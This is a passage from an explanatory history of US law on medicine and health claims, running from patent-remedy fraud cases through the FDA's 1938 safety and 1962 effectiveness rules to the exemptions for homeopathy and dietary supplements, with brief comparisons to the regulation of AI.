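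In the US Supreme Court's *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1916), the manufacturer argued that the amendment was unconstitutional. Relying on the magnetic healers' case, it said Congress had entered "the domain of speculation", where nobody could tell in advance what was illegal. It also objected that a circular inside the package was not part of the label. The justices rejected both arguments by seven votes to none, with Holmes in the majority, according to Ballotpedia's *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States of America (1916)*.

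Hughes wrote the opinion this time. He explained that Congress had deliberately kept the law out of matters on which doctors honestly disagreed. Prosecutors had to prove an "actual intent to deceive", though they could infer it from the circumstances. Hughes answered the complaint that a manufacturer was entitled to his views about his own drug by saying that "state of mind is itself a fact". A court could decide whether a seller believed what he had printed, even if it could not settle a dispute between schools of medicine. Sellers also knew more about their products than customers did, so the law could hold them to good faith.

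This moved the fact-or-opinion problem from the medicine to the seller's intent, which courts had long judged in ordinary fraud cases. Some patent medicine makers had also given prosecutors useful evidence. Samuel Hartman, the owner of Peruna, would have had trouble explaining in court what he had told Adams about drugs.

But the amendment also made sincere belief a defence, so a quack who believed his own claims could go on making them. He might point to customers' grateful letters as the reason for his belief. The less he had investigated, the more plausible his sincerity might look, so a manufacturer who tested his tonic, got bad results and kept selling it would have been easier to convict than one who had never tested anything. The Eckman company did not put this defence to a jury, because it chose to challenge the law and left the government's allegations about its product unanswered.

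The tonic was still being sold after the ruling. In August 1922 federal lawyers asked a California court to condemn about 400 dozen bottles of it in San Francisco and Sacramento. The Bureau of Chemistry's *Misbranding of Eckman's alterative* reports that the contents were 94.4 percent water, with some calcium chloride, plant extracts, and clove oil for flavour. Officials now objected to claims about asthma, bronchitis, stubborn coughs and "pulmonary troubles", which no longer named tuberculosis or pneumonia.

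The company that had shipped the bottles agreed to a judgment against them. It got them back after paying costs and giving a bond, on condition that it made them comply with the Act. Because the offence lay in the claims, the law put pressure on sellers to change those, but a product that was almost entirely water could stay on the market if its owner described it more carefully.

### Kelp and the limits of disagreement

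The Sherley Amendment did not apply to the Post Office, which had its own fraud law. In *Reilly v. Pinkus* (1949), the US Supreme Court returned to the question it had faced in 1902. Pinkus sold "Dr. Phillips' Kelp-I-Dine Reducing Plan", which was half a teaspoon of powdered seaweed a day and a recommended diet. He advertised that customers could "eat plenty" and safely lose three to five pounds a week, even if they had diabetes.

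At the Post Office hearing, two doctors testified for the government that iodine, the supposedly active substance in kelp, was useless for losing weight. They also considered the diet too drastic to follow without medical supervision. Pinkus called one doctor, who said physicians did use iodine for weight loss. But he conceded that an effective daily dose would be fifty to sixty times what the kelp supplied, and that the diet might harm people with heart disease, tuberculosis or anaemia.

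The Postmaster General issued a fraud order, and two lower courts blocked it. They reasoned that the government had only opinions, since the doctors disagreed, and that opinions alone could not support a finding of fraud under the magnetic healers' case. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. Justice Hugo Black wrote that one dissenting expert could not automatically defeat a charge of fraud, especially if he clung to a technique that "reliable scientific experiences" had thoroughly discredited. The government's experts also did not have to test the product themselves before a tribunal could rely on their judgment.

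Even if doctors still disagreed about the value of iodine, there was enough evidence that Pinkus's advertisements had misrepresented the plan as a whole, since his own witness had undermined the claims about the dose and the diet. The Court had reasoned similarly in an earlier case, *Leach v. Carlile*, where it held that a dispute over whether a product had any value did not protect claims far beyond anything it could do.

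Black kept the 1902 rule for fields in which knowledge had not yet "been crystallized in the crucible of experience". He feared that the Postmaster General could otherwise condemn new ideas simply because some experts were attached to old ones. Black's rule is more useful than Peckham's because it takes the quality of the evidence into account and allows the answer to change as medicine improves. A judge must still decide when a question is settled, and Black did not say how much evidence or agreement that takes.

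Pinkus nevertheless won, because the government had not properly proved his intent. The hearing officer had treated good faith as irrelevant. He had also stopped Pinkus's lawyer from questioning the government's doctors about medical books that disagreed with them, including some that described kelp as a fat reducer. Black reasoned that a tribunal may infer that a seller knew a claim was false if scientists universally reject it, but that this inference is weaker if some respectable authorities support the claim. So expert disagreement no longer ended a fraud case, but it remained evidence that the seller might be sincere.

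The Court left the Postmaster General free to reopen the case. Black pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission could act against such advertising without proving fraud. The Commission had ordered the seller of another slimming product to stop making similar claims, but the firm could keep selling it. A postal fraud order could destroy a business, so Black insisted on clear proof of dishonesty before the government used one. Deception suits against AI companies involve the same choice between proving that a statement is misleading and proving that the speaker is dishonest.

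## Proof of safety and effectiveness before sale, 1938 to 1979

In the cases about magnetic healing, cancer pills and kelp, officials acted after the product was on sale, and they had to prove that the seller had said something false or dishonest. Between 1938 and 1962 Congress reversed this for new drugs by creating approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and a regulator, in this case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), may refuse its release based on the results. Officials no longer had to decide which school of medicine was right, because they could ask what studies the manufacturer had done. Homeopathic remedies and dietary supplements largely escaped these requirements, but the system still applies to ordinary drugs, and some people now propose copying it for AI.

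### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors gave sulfanilamide as a tablet or powder for streptococcal infections, often with dramatic results. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. As Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the firm sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

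Nobody had checked whether the elixir was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, which causes kidney failure, and many of the victims were children with sore throats. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the number of people poisoned as 105.

Selling an untested poison was not a crime, so the FDA could seize the bottles only because they were misbranded. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. Justice Holmes had said the 1906 Act covered this kind of false statement about what a product was. If Massengill had called the mixture a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. One found a bottle on a fresh grave in South Carolina, where the dead man's family had left it according to custom. The searchers and the firm recovered all but about six of the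 240 gallons Massengill had made. The company paid a $26,000 fine for misbranding, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*.

The older ways of judging a medicine would not have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was dangerous. Massengill had a good reputation, and a Mississippi doctor who lost six patients called it "a great and reputable pharmaceutical firm". Prosecutors could not have proved fraud, since nobody had meant to deceive anyone. The medical claim was partly true, because sulfanilamide did treat streptococcal infections. The owner, Samuel Massengill, said there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product". But a few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

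### The safety test of 1938

Congress had stalled over replacing the 1906 Act, and the deaths hastened the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. It required a firm to file an application before selling a "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for its intended use. The FDA could refuse the application if the evidence did not show that the drug was safe, even if nothing showed that it was dangerous. Gaps in medical knowledge, which had protected the seller in the magnetic healers' case, could now keep a new drug off the market.

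The Act also removed the need to prove intent to defraud in misbranding cases, according to the FDA (2018). That ended the advantage the Sherley Amendment had given sellers who sincerely believed in worthless remedies.

But the application took effect automatically unless the FDA refused it within a fixed period, and it could generally refuse only on safety grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) describes what this meant for Lutrexin, which the firm Hynson sold for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The FDA told Hynson that its studies were not controlled well enough to support the claims, and urged it not to recommend the drug for miscarriage. The FDA still let the application take effect, because Lutrexin had passed the safety test.

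The FDA did consider effectiveness when a drug was very toxic or treated a life-threatening disease. In those cases officials could not judge whether a risk was acceptable without knowing what the patient stood to gain.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The campaign for a law requiring proof of effectiveness began before the thalidomide disaster helped to pass it. Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee started investigating the drug industry in December 1959, and he introduced a bill in April 1961. In March 1962 President Kennedy told Congress that doctors and consumers should be assured that every drug on the market was safe and effective.

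While the bill was before the Senate, the public learned of widespread birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative, during pregnancy. According to an appendix to the Sixth Circuit appeals court's decision in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Senate committee then reviewed the subject again and recommended several amendments on 20 August. The Senate passed the bill three days later without a dissenting vote, and it became law on 10 October.

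Thalidomide was a safety disaster, and the worst of it happened in Europe. Ballentine credits the 1938 Act's section on new drugs with sparing the United States a similar disaster. Thalidomide was therefore an argument for testing drugs for harm, which American law already required. It was a much weaker argument for also requiring firms to prove that their drugs worked.

Kefauver and four colleagues also wrote that a harmless but useless drug could injure patients, because doctors usually prescribed it in place of an older one that worked. Doctors could not keep up with 400 new drugs a year, and according to the Senate hearings, manufacturers were spending $5,000 a year per physician on salesmen, samples and other promotion. A Fortune article quoted in the House of Representatives said that doctors responded to the same emotional appeals as laymen. Congress was now hearing that doctors also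 needed protection from advertising, whereas sixty years earlier the American Medical Association had treated advertising only to doctors as a mark of an ethical product.

### What counts as substantial evidence

Since 1962 a firm has had to supply "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. The experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from these studies that the drug will do what the seller claims when used as its labelling describes.

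"Well-controlled" means that the researchers have something to compare their results with. FDA regulations issued in September 1969 accepted three kinds of comparison. Researchers could give the control group a dummy treatment, or a drug already known to work if leaving patients untreated would be unethical. They could also compare their patients with past cases if the disease ran a predictable course, as acute childhood leukaemia did at the time. They had to confirm that patients had the disease, assign them to groups without bias, and check that the groups were similar in such things as age and length of illness. Uncontrolled studies could support a good trial but not replace one. Isolated case reports did not count at all, which ruled out testimonial letters as evidence.

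The experts must have the scientific training and experience to evaluate the drug, and they must base their conclusion on the studies. They need not all agree, because Congress required "substantial" evidence rather than a "preponderance" and asked only what experts *could* responsibly conclude. This standard is nearly the reverse of Justice Hughes's test from 1911, which would have let a seller go free if informed people disagreed about his remedy. After 1962, such disagreement did not excuse a seller from having adequate studies, though a seller who had them could still succeed despite it.

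The seller still chooses what to claim. A firm that says its drug relieves pain has to show that it does, but need not show that it cures anything. Even a claim as modest as the later one that Eckman's Alterative helped stubborn coughs would have needed a trial under the 1962 rule.

The reference to labelled conditions ties the evidence to a particular dose, disease and type of patient. A trial in adults with pneumonia provides little evidence about children with bronchitis, so a firm that wants to recommend a drug for both needs more evidence.

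Congress also ended automatic approval. The FDA now had 180 days to approve or reject an application, and a drug could not go on sale without its consent.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

The new rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had already cleared for safety. The agency had let 9,457 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of the drugs they covered were still on sale. Firms had two years to gather evidence that these drugs worked.

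In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to review the claims. According to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013), 180 specialists sat on thirty panels, each covering a type of drug. They used the manufacturers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature. The FDA's order, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*, gave the manufacturers sixty days to send their labels, any relevant unpublished data and about five to ten key references.

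The panels judged each claim separately, so a drug could pass for one disease and fail for another. They rated claims as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. Two further grades were "ineffective as a fixed combination", for mixtures, and "effective, but", for drugs about which the panel had a reservation.

They evaluated about 16,500 claims and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. 434 drugs, or roughly 11 percent, were effective for everything their makers claimed. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* quotes slightly lower totals from the FDA, about 3,400 products and more than 16,000 uses.

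The study established that doctors had been prescribing thousands of products, many for years, without good evidence for much of what the labels said. Its figures do not mean that 70 percent of the claims were false. Until 1962 most firms had no legal reason to run a controlled trial of effectiveness, and in several categories of heart and circulation drugs reviewers found no well-designed trials.

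It took far longer to act on the findings than to make them. The FDA lets a drug stay on sale while its case is open. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on a group of hormone tablets in May 2026, sixty years after the review began, and lists five proceedings as still open.

### Panalba

Panalba was the hardest test of the new rule, because so many doctors liked it. The Upjohn Company of Kalamazoo, Michigan, had sold this mixture of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin since 1957. Upjohn said that 23,000 physicians regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses. Panalba products and related mixtures brought in over $30 million a year, about 12 percent of the company's sales.

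All thirty members of the panels on infection drugs agreed that fixed combinations of antibiotics, such as Upjohn's Panalba, should leave the market. Mintz reported in *FDA and Panalba* (1969) that no mixture did better than its ingredients used separately. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, estimated that about one patient in five would have an allergic or similar reaction to the novobiocin in Panalba. Most of these reactions were rashes, but some patients suffered severe liver damage, and Upjohn had reported twelve deaths among Panalba users. Doctors also could not adjust the dose of one antibiotic in the mixture without changing the other.

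Tetracycline works against many infections, so the 23,000 doctors may have been right that their patients recovered on Panalba. But they could not tell from this experience whether the novobiocin had helped, because they did not give similar patients tetracycline alone and compare the results.

Upjohn had sponsored studies that did make this comparison. In March 1969 an FDA inspector searching the company's files found several, from 1960 and earlier, that it had failed to submit as the regulations required. In one double-blind trial, a doctor named Bennett Billow treated fifty people with pneumonia and found that Panalba worked no better than tetracycline. Other studies found less of each antibiotic in the blood after a dose of Panalba than after either drug alone. Upjohn said that no valid conclusions could be drawn from this work. A trial of fifty patients could indeed miss a modest benefit.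 But Upjohn had to produce evidence that the mixture was better, and it had not done so after selling Panalba for twelve years.

#### The evidence Upjohn offered

Upjohn sent the FDA 54 documents, many of them testimonials. Only three described studies with even partial controls. One compared another Upjohn mixture of the same two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, with tetracycline alone in patients with bronchitis. Ley noticed that 9 of the 60 patients on the mixture were having their first attack, against 3 of the 63 on tetracycline. First attacks usually clear up more easily than chronic ones, so the mixture could have looked better even if the novobiocin did nothing. The study had enrolled 143 patients, but these figures covered only 123.

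Upjohn argued that its evidence as a whole, including clinical experience around the world, was enough. It also said that a proper trial would be costly and take about two years. A lawyer for the drug manufacturers' association objected to "an authoritarian official determination of what is good for medicine".

The FDA ordered the mixtures off the market in September 1969, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the order the following year. The judges ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not, on their own, substantial evidence. They quoted the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had pointed out that there is "no magical safety in numbers", since one generation bleeds the sick and the next scoffs at the practice.

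The American Medical Association was divided over fixed combinations. Its Council on Drugs had called them irrational for at least a dozen years, but the Association's journal kept running advertisements for them. Mintz reports that the Association drew almost half its income from drug advertising in the journal. When the chairmen of the five infection panels wrote a warning to the profession, the journal's editor refused to print it, and the New England Journal of Medicine published it instead.

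### Weinberger v. Hynson

The FDA would have had to hold thousands of full hearings if every manufacturer had a right to one before the agency withdrew a drug. In 1973 the Supreme Court considered whether the agency could refuse a hearing, in a case about Lutrexin, which the FDA had earlier allowed onto the market on evidence of safety alone. Hynson, the manufacturer, had sent the review panel a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA later decided that the firm had no adequate studies, denied it a hearing and withdrew approval of the drug.

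Justice William Douglas wrote that the FDA could skip the hearing if a firm's submission plainly contained no studies of the required kind. He explained that Congress had worried that doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". The regulations set out in detail what a firm had to provide, so manufacturers had fair notice.

Hynson also argued that its drug was not "new". The law required proof only for new drugs, and a drug stopped being new once experts generally recognised it as safe and effective. A firm might therefore have avoided a trial by finding enough doctors to say that its product was generally accepted. Douglas prevented this by holding that expert agreement counted only if it rested on substantial evidence. In the companion cases about copies of approved drugs, he also confirmed that the FDA could decide the status of a whole group of similar products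 at once.

In the Court's 1902 opinion, Justice Peckham could find no exact standard for judging a healer's claims. By 1973 the justices could instead check whether the manufacturer had run the right kind of study, which is much easier for a judge than deciding whether a medicine works.

The written standard of evidence narrowed the dispute, but somebody still had to judge whether a particular study met it. The justices differed over whether Hynson's studies were good enough to justify a hearing, and a majority thought they were. Hynson therefore got its hearing, though it lost most of its legal arguments.

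### Laetrile and the meaning of "safe"

In 1975 terminally ill cancer patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from blocking shipments of Laetrile, a name for several substances related to a chemical in fruit kernels. The FDA found no adequate studies of its safety or effectiveness. A federal appeals court sided with the patients, reasoning that the words "safe" and "effective" could not sensibly apply to people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment.

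The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a drug did not have to cure anyone to be effective. It had to fulfil its seller's claims by some objective measure, such as longer life, better physical condition or less pain, all of which matter to a dying patient.

Few if any drugs are free of risk for everyone, Marshall wrote, so the FDA usually counted a drug as safe if its expected benefit to patients was worth the risk of taking it. By this definition, a highly toxic cancer drug can be safe if it prolongs life enough, and an otherwise harmless drug can be unsafe if a patient takes it instead of a treatment that works.

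Doctors also could not reliably say in advance who was terminally ill. Some critically ill patients responded to ordinary treatment, and a few had unexpected remissions. A patient who switched to Laetrile shortly before improving might have credited it with the recovery, much as buyers of tonics had done.

The opinion did not declare Laetrile worthless. An application to test it in patients was pending, and the law already let patients take unapproved drugs in approved research. Over 90,000 cancer patients had joined such programmes in 1977. Marshall worried about what else sellers might offer the dying if the law did not protect them. He listed earlier supposed cancer cures, including coloured floodlamps and a paste made with Limburger cheese.

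Officials can apply this definition of "safe", but it does not specify how much benefit outweighs a given harm. Patients with the same disease may weigh that differently. Because the law treats safety as a single judgement for a given use, it leaves most of the weighing to the FDA.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to this system is that it delays useful drugs and prevents others from being developed. Trials take time and money, as Upjohn complained, and applications under the 1938 Act already averaged about thirty volumes, a stack ten to twelve feet high. Officials also have a reason to be cautious, because if they approve a harmful drug, grieving families will write to the president, as they did in 1937, while patients who might have benefited from a drug that never reached the market rarely know it.

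Fewer new drugs appeared after the rules tightened. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical review, quotes a 1983 survey of the research by Grabowski and Vernon, which concluded that studies did not generally support the idea that the decline was concentrated in marginal or ineffective drugs. This weakens one possible defence of the law, that it mostly kept out useless drugs as intended, but it does not show how many valuable drugs patients lost.

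The same review argues that people with rare diseases suffer most. Satisfying the FDA costs a firm about the same whether a drug might help a thousand people or ten million, so drugs for the smallest markets are the first to become unprofitable. The review cites an estimate that rare diseases together affect up to 10 percent of Americans. Looser rules would not have produced treatments for all of them, but the reasoning about cost is sound.

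The best reply is that drugs that do not work also harm patients, who suffer the side effects, as Panalba's users did, and may go without something better. Without a trial, neither the firm nor the FDA can tell which of the waiting drugs are useful. Critics who count only the patients who waited for a good drug leave out those the delay protected from a bad one.

Some critics think the FDA is too lenient. *FDA Approved — And Ineffective*, an investigation based on government records, found that the agency approved 429 drugs from 2013 to 2022, most of them on inadequate evidence that they worked. If so, the FDA applies the 1962 standard more loosely than its wording suggests, and relaxing it further would be harder to justify. Other critics still complain about delay, most recently in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026). Nobody can count exactly how many lives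 the standard has saved and how many have been lost to delay, because that would require knowing how patients would have fared on drugs that firms abandoned or never developed.

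## Homeopathy and dietary supplements, exempt from the proof required of drugs

After 1962 American law had a practical test of whether a medicine worked, but two large groups of products stayed on sale without passing it. Homeopathic remedies are legally drugs, yet for decades the FDA chose not to apply the test to them. Vitamins, minerals and herbs are mostly exempt because Congress classed them as a kind of food in 1994. Both exemptions depend on a product's category rather than on evidence of its effects.

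### Senator Copeland's pharmacopoeia

Royal Copeland, a New York senator and homeopathic doctor, introduced the first version of the 1938 Act in 1933. Its supporters needed five years and a day to get it through Congress, according to Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Copeland added a provision recognising the Homeopathic Pharmacopoeia of the United States alongside the two reference books that ordinary pharmacists used. Homeopaths had first published this book of manufacturing standards in 1897, according to HPUS's *Publication History*.

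Homeopaths treat a patient with a tiny dose of something that would cause the same symptoms in a healthy person, and they believe that diluting a remedy further makes it stronger. "20X" on a label means the maker diluted the substance tenfold twenty times, leaving one part in 100 billion billion. Homeopaths traditionally chose remedies through "provings", in which healthy volunteers took a substance and recorded their symptoms. A proving cannot show that the diluted version cures anyone, because the volunteers are not ill. So an inspector can use the pharmacopoeia to check whether a maker prepared a remedy correctly, but not whether the remedy works.

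Copeland's provision made everything in the homeopathic book legally a drug, which is nearly the opposite of the exemption it is often called. According to the FDA's *Homeopathic Drug Products* (2022), nothing in the Act excuses these drugs from the rules on approval or misbranding, and the agency has never found one that experts generally recognise as safe and effective. All of them therefore need FDA approval, which none has received.

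### How the FDA made an exemption

The FDA itself created the exemption for homeopathic products. When it began reviewing non-prescription medicines in 1972, it put these products in a separate category to review later, but never reviewed them. In 1988 it issued a guide to when companies could sell them without approval. The label had to include the word "homeopathic" and name at least one condition the product was meant to treat. Companies could sell remedies without a prescription only for illnesses that buyers could diagnose themselves and that would pass without treatment.

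The last condition kept homeopathic cancer cures off the open shelves. But it also limited the trade to illnesses where a customer's experience is most misleading, since nearly everyone with a cold gets better without treatment.

The guide did not guarantee that the products were harmless either. By 2009 the FDA had received more than 130 reports of people losing their sense of smell after using Zicam, a homeopathic zinc product for the nose. In 2016 the agency found 99 reports, possibly related to teething products, that were consistent with belladonna poisoning and included infant deaths and seizures. Some homeopathic teething tablets contained far more belladonna than their labels stated. Both kinds of product had appeared to meet the guide's conditions.

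The FDA withdrew the guide in 2019. Its replacement, issued in December 2022, lists the products the agency will pursue first, including those with reports of injury, those for serious diseases, those for infants or pregnant women, and anything injected or put in the eye. The agency expects many homeopathic products to fall outside these groups. It can act against any unapproved product at any time, but in practice most can probably stay on sale.

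An advocacy group and a distributor sued, arguing among other things that Congress meant to give homeopathic drugs an easier path to market. In July 2025 a federal court rejected most of their case. Claud and van Laack (2025), in *Court Decision Dilutes Hopes of Homeopathic Industry for New Regulatory Pathways*, report that the judge left open whether the FDA's safety concerns justified refusing an earlier petition to treat these products as exempt from approval. The agency has since become more active. Professional Formulas' *New FDA action against homeopathy*, written for the trade, reports 13 warning letters between late August and mid-November 2025, compared with six in all of 2024.

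### Selling a remedy by admitting there is no evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, took a different approach. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Marketing Claims for OTC Homeopathic Drugs* (2016) covers products for the same minor illnesses and holds claims about them to the standard for any other drug. For claims to treat a disease, that standard has generally meant well-designed tests in people. The FTC found no valid studies of effectiveness for the vast majority of these products, so it considers the usual claims likely to mislead.

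A seller without such studies can still advertise if he makes clear to customers that there is no scientific evidence that the product works and that the claims rest only on theories from the 1700s that most modern medical experts reject. He must put this disclosure close to the claim and cannot undercut it with testimonials. The Commission acknowledged the "inherent contradiction" in telling people that a product works and that no evidence supports it, and advised sellers to survey customers to find out what they understood.

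This approach avoids the problem that led the government to lose the magnetic healers' case. The Commission does not have to prove that homeopathy is false or that the seller is insincere, because the seller must have evidence before making the claim. The Commission quotes a federal appeals court's remark that "proof is what separates an effect new to science from a swindle". The approach also leaves the product available to anyone who still wants it. Its weakness is enforcement. By its own account, the Commission had rarely challenged homeopathic claims in the four decades before the policy.

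### The supplements law of 1994

Before 1994, the FDA tended to treat supplement ingredients as food additives, which needed its approval, according to *Common questions and misconceptions about dietary supplements and the industry*. Congress ended this practice by unanimously passing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act.

The Act defines a dietary supplement as a product that people swallow, that contains vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids or certain other substances, and that is labeled "dietary supplement". Such a product counts as a food, so its maker does not have to prove that it works.

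Supplement sellers may describe how an ingredient affects the structure or function of the body, but they may not claim to treat a disease. They must print a disclaimer in bold type beside any structure or function claim. The FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) gives the wording: the FDA has not evaluated the statement, and the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". Sellers are supposed to have sound evidence for their claims, but no official checks it before the product goes on sale.

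The FTC concluded in its homeopathy policy that a statement that the FDA has not evaluated a product does not adequately tell buyers that evidence may be missing. For supplements, a regulation requires the disclaimer on each label panel that carries a claim, but the FDA admits that it has "rarely, if ever" enforced this. In December 2025 the FDA announced that it did not intend to enforce the requirement while it considered changing the regulation, and that it would probably propose dropping the requirement. The disclaimer must still appear on the label and be linked to each claim.

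Finally, the Act puts the burden of proof on the government. Officials presume that ingredients already on sale in October 1994 are safe. For a newer one, the maker must notify the FDA and give a reason for thinking it safe, such as a history of use, but does not have to test it. Daniells (2026), in *NDI notifications*, reports that the FDA's final guidance of October 2026 suggests 25 years of documented use as a benchmark. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the agency generally must show "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury". *ISSN exercise & sports nutrition review update* notes that it need not prove anyone has been hurt. Even so, a lack of evidence about safety favours the seller of a supplement, whereas since 1938 it has counted against the maker of a new drug.

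#### One tablet, two sentences

A company that makes calcium tablets can print "calcium builds strong bones" on the box, add the disclaimer and start selling them. *Botanical Supplements* (Taylor, 2004) gives the calcium statement as an example of a permitted claim about the body.

If the company changes the sentence to "treats osteoporosis", a disease that weakens bones, it declares a new intended use and the tablet becomes a drug. Unless experts already recognise the tablet as safe and effective for osteoporosis, the company needs FDA approval, which requires substantial evidence from controlled studies. Selling it without approval would break the law, even though the calcium, the dose and the factory are the same.

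An official can apply this distinction just by reading the box. But a customer who fears osteoporosis may well take the first sentence to mean the second, and the company gains from the misunderstanding. The sellers of Eckman's Alterative had softened their claims in a similar way. Makers of wellness chatbots now have the same reason to choose their words carefully.

The two exemptions also have oddly different labeling rules. Regulators can stop a company from naming a disease on a vitamin tablet's label, but under the 1988 guide, the maker of a homeopathic pill had to name a condition, even if the pill contained no detectable trace of its supposed ingredient.

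#### Ingredients that drug companies studied first

The 1994 Act's "race to market" provision, as lawyers call it, generally bars an ingredient from supplements if a company studied it as a drug before anyone sold it as a supplement. In September 2025 the FDA reversed itself and allowed nicotinamide mononucleotide (NMN) as a supplement, according to Venable's *FDA Declares Nicotinamide Mononucleotide Is a Dietary Supplement* (2025). In November 2026 it proposed a rule to allow N-acetylcysteine (NAC), which it had ruled out in 2022. The agency had never before used its power to make such an exception, according to Stern's *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate* (2026).

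*New bill seeks to fix drug preclusion provision* (Daniells, 2026) describes a bill introduced in September 2026 that would narrow the exclusion. The exclusion protects companies that invest in drug research by stopping competitors from selling the same substance without trials. But it makes an ingredient's status depend on who studied or sold it first, which does not show whether the ingredient is safe.

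### What happened after 1994

The number of supplements on sale grew from about 4,000 in 1994 to about 29,000 in 2003 and more than 55,000 in 2012. There may now be as many as 100,000, according to the American College of Physicians' *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health* (2026). These estimates come from different sources, but the increase is too large to be explained by differences in counting. It shows that the law made supplements easy to sell, but not whether customers were better or worse off.

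The best evidence on harm comes from *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller, Shehab, Weidle and colleagues, 2015). Trained staff reviewed records of emergency visits from 2004 to 2013 at 63 hospitals chosen to represent the whole country. They found 3,667 cases in which the treating doctor had explicitly blamed a supplement. From these, the researchers estimated about 23,000 such visits a year nationally, with a margin of error from about 18,600 to 27,400. Roughly 2,150 of the patients were hospitalized each year.

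About a fifth of the visits involved children who had swallowed supplements unsupervised, and many older patients had choked on pills or had trouble swallowing them. Childproof caps or smaller tablets would have helped these people more than trials of effectiveness. Weight-loss and energy products accounted for 72 percent of the visits for palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart, and more than half of the patients with these symptoms were aged 20 to 34.

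The estimate is probably too low, because doctors cannot blame a supplement that the patient has not mentioned, and because it excludes patients who died. But about half of American adults had taken a supplement in the previous month, so the total comes to roughly one visit a year for every 5,000 adult users. The herbal trade association responded that the figures demonstrate relative safety (NutraIngredients-USA, *AHPA NEJM ER visits study actually demonstrates the relative safety of supplements*). That is reasonable for supplements on average, but the average includes multivitamins, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a weight-loss pill.

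#### Ephedra

Ephedra, a herb long used in Chinese medicine for asthma, became one of the most popular American supplements for losing weight and improving athletic performance. Its main active compound, ephedrine, raises blood pressure and heart rate. Interest grew after European reports that ephedrine worked as a prescription drug for weight loss, according to *Analytical Challenges and Metrological Approaches to Ensuring Dietary Supplement Quality*. Companies were selling a substance with strong effects on the body under rules designed for food.

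Reports of strokes, fainting and disturbed heart rhythms accumulated in the early 1990s. In 1997 the FDA proposed limiting the dose but leaving the products on sale. It needed clear evidence of harm to do more, and it had recently lost several important court cases. It also depended on voluntary reports, and Taylor cites an estimate that it heard of fewer than 1 percent of the injuries connected with supplements.

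In February 2003 a pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles died after taking a supplement containing ephedra. The FDA announced a ban at the end of that year, and it took effect in April 2004, about seven years after the first proposal. *Commonly Used Dietary Supplements on Coagulation Function during Surgery* cites more than 800 reported adverse events linked to ephedra's stimulant compounds, some of them fatal.

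Ilene Ringel Heller, a lawyer for a consumer group, told Taylor that the FDA succeeded by changing its argument, weighing ephedra's benefits against its risks and concluding that the risk was unreasonable. This is close to how the agency judges drug safety. George Lucier, a government adviser on toxicology, objected that nobody can weigh benefit against harm well without good data on both. The makers did not have to produce those data before selling, so the government had to build its case from reports of injured customers.

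Congress has since required companies to report serious injuries, which fixes part of the problem, but the FDA still learns of an injury only after the customer has bought the product.

### The dispute over "alternative medicine"

In July 2026 the American College of Physicians called on Congress to require FDA approval for every supplement, including those already on sale. Trade groups objected. The Council for Responsible Nutrition said that supplements should not have to show "drug-like efficacy" before sale (Stern, 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*). The Natural Products Association (2026) predicted higher prices and fewer products.

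Defenders of the 1994 law also argue that a company cannot easily patent a common herb, so if it pays for a trial, its competitors can use the result for free. One industry executive told Taylor that a company can patent its extraction process instead. That may work for a herb whose strength depends on how it is prepared, but it would help much less with a plain calcium tablet. An approval rule could remove such products from sale even when they are harmless and some people need them. The College itself accepts that some vitamins and minerals are thoroughly tested.

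Critics mainly argue that "alternative medicine" is not a separate kind of medicine. Marcia Angell and Jerome Kassirer, then editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, wrote in 1998 that there is only medicine that has been adequately tested and medicine that has not. On this view, a herb that passes a good trial is simply medicine, and a long history of use does not exempt it from testing. Science-Based Medicine's *Safe dietary supplements can land you in the emergency room* argues that a herb that affects the body does so because it contains a drug, so it can also cause harm in the way a drug does. Ephedra is a good example.

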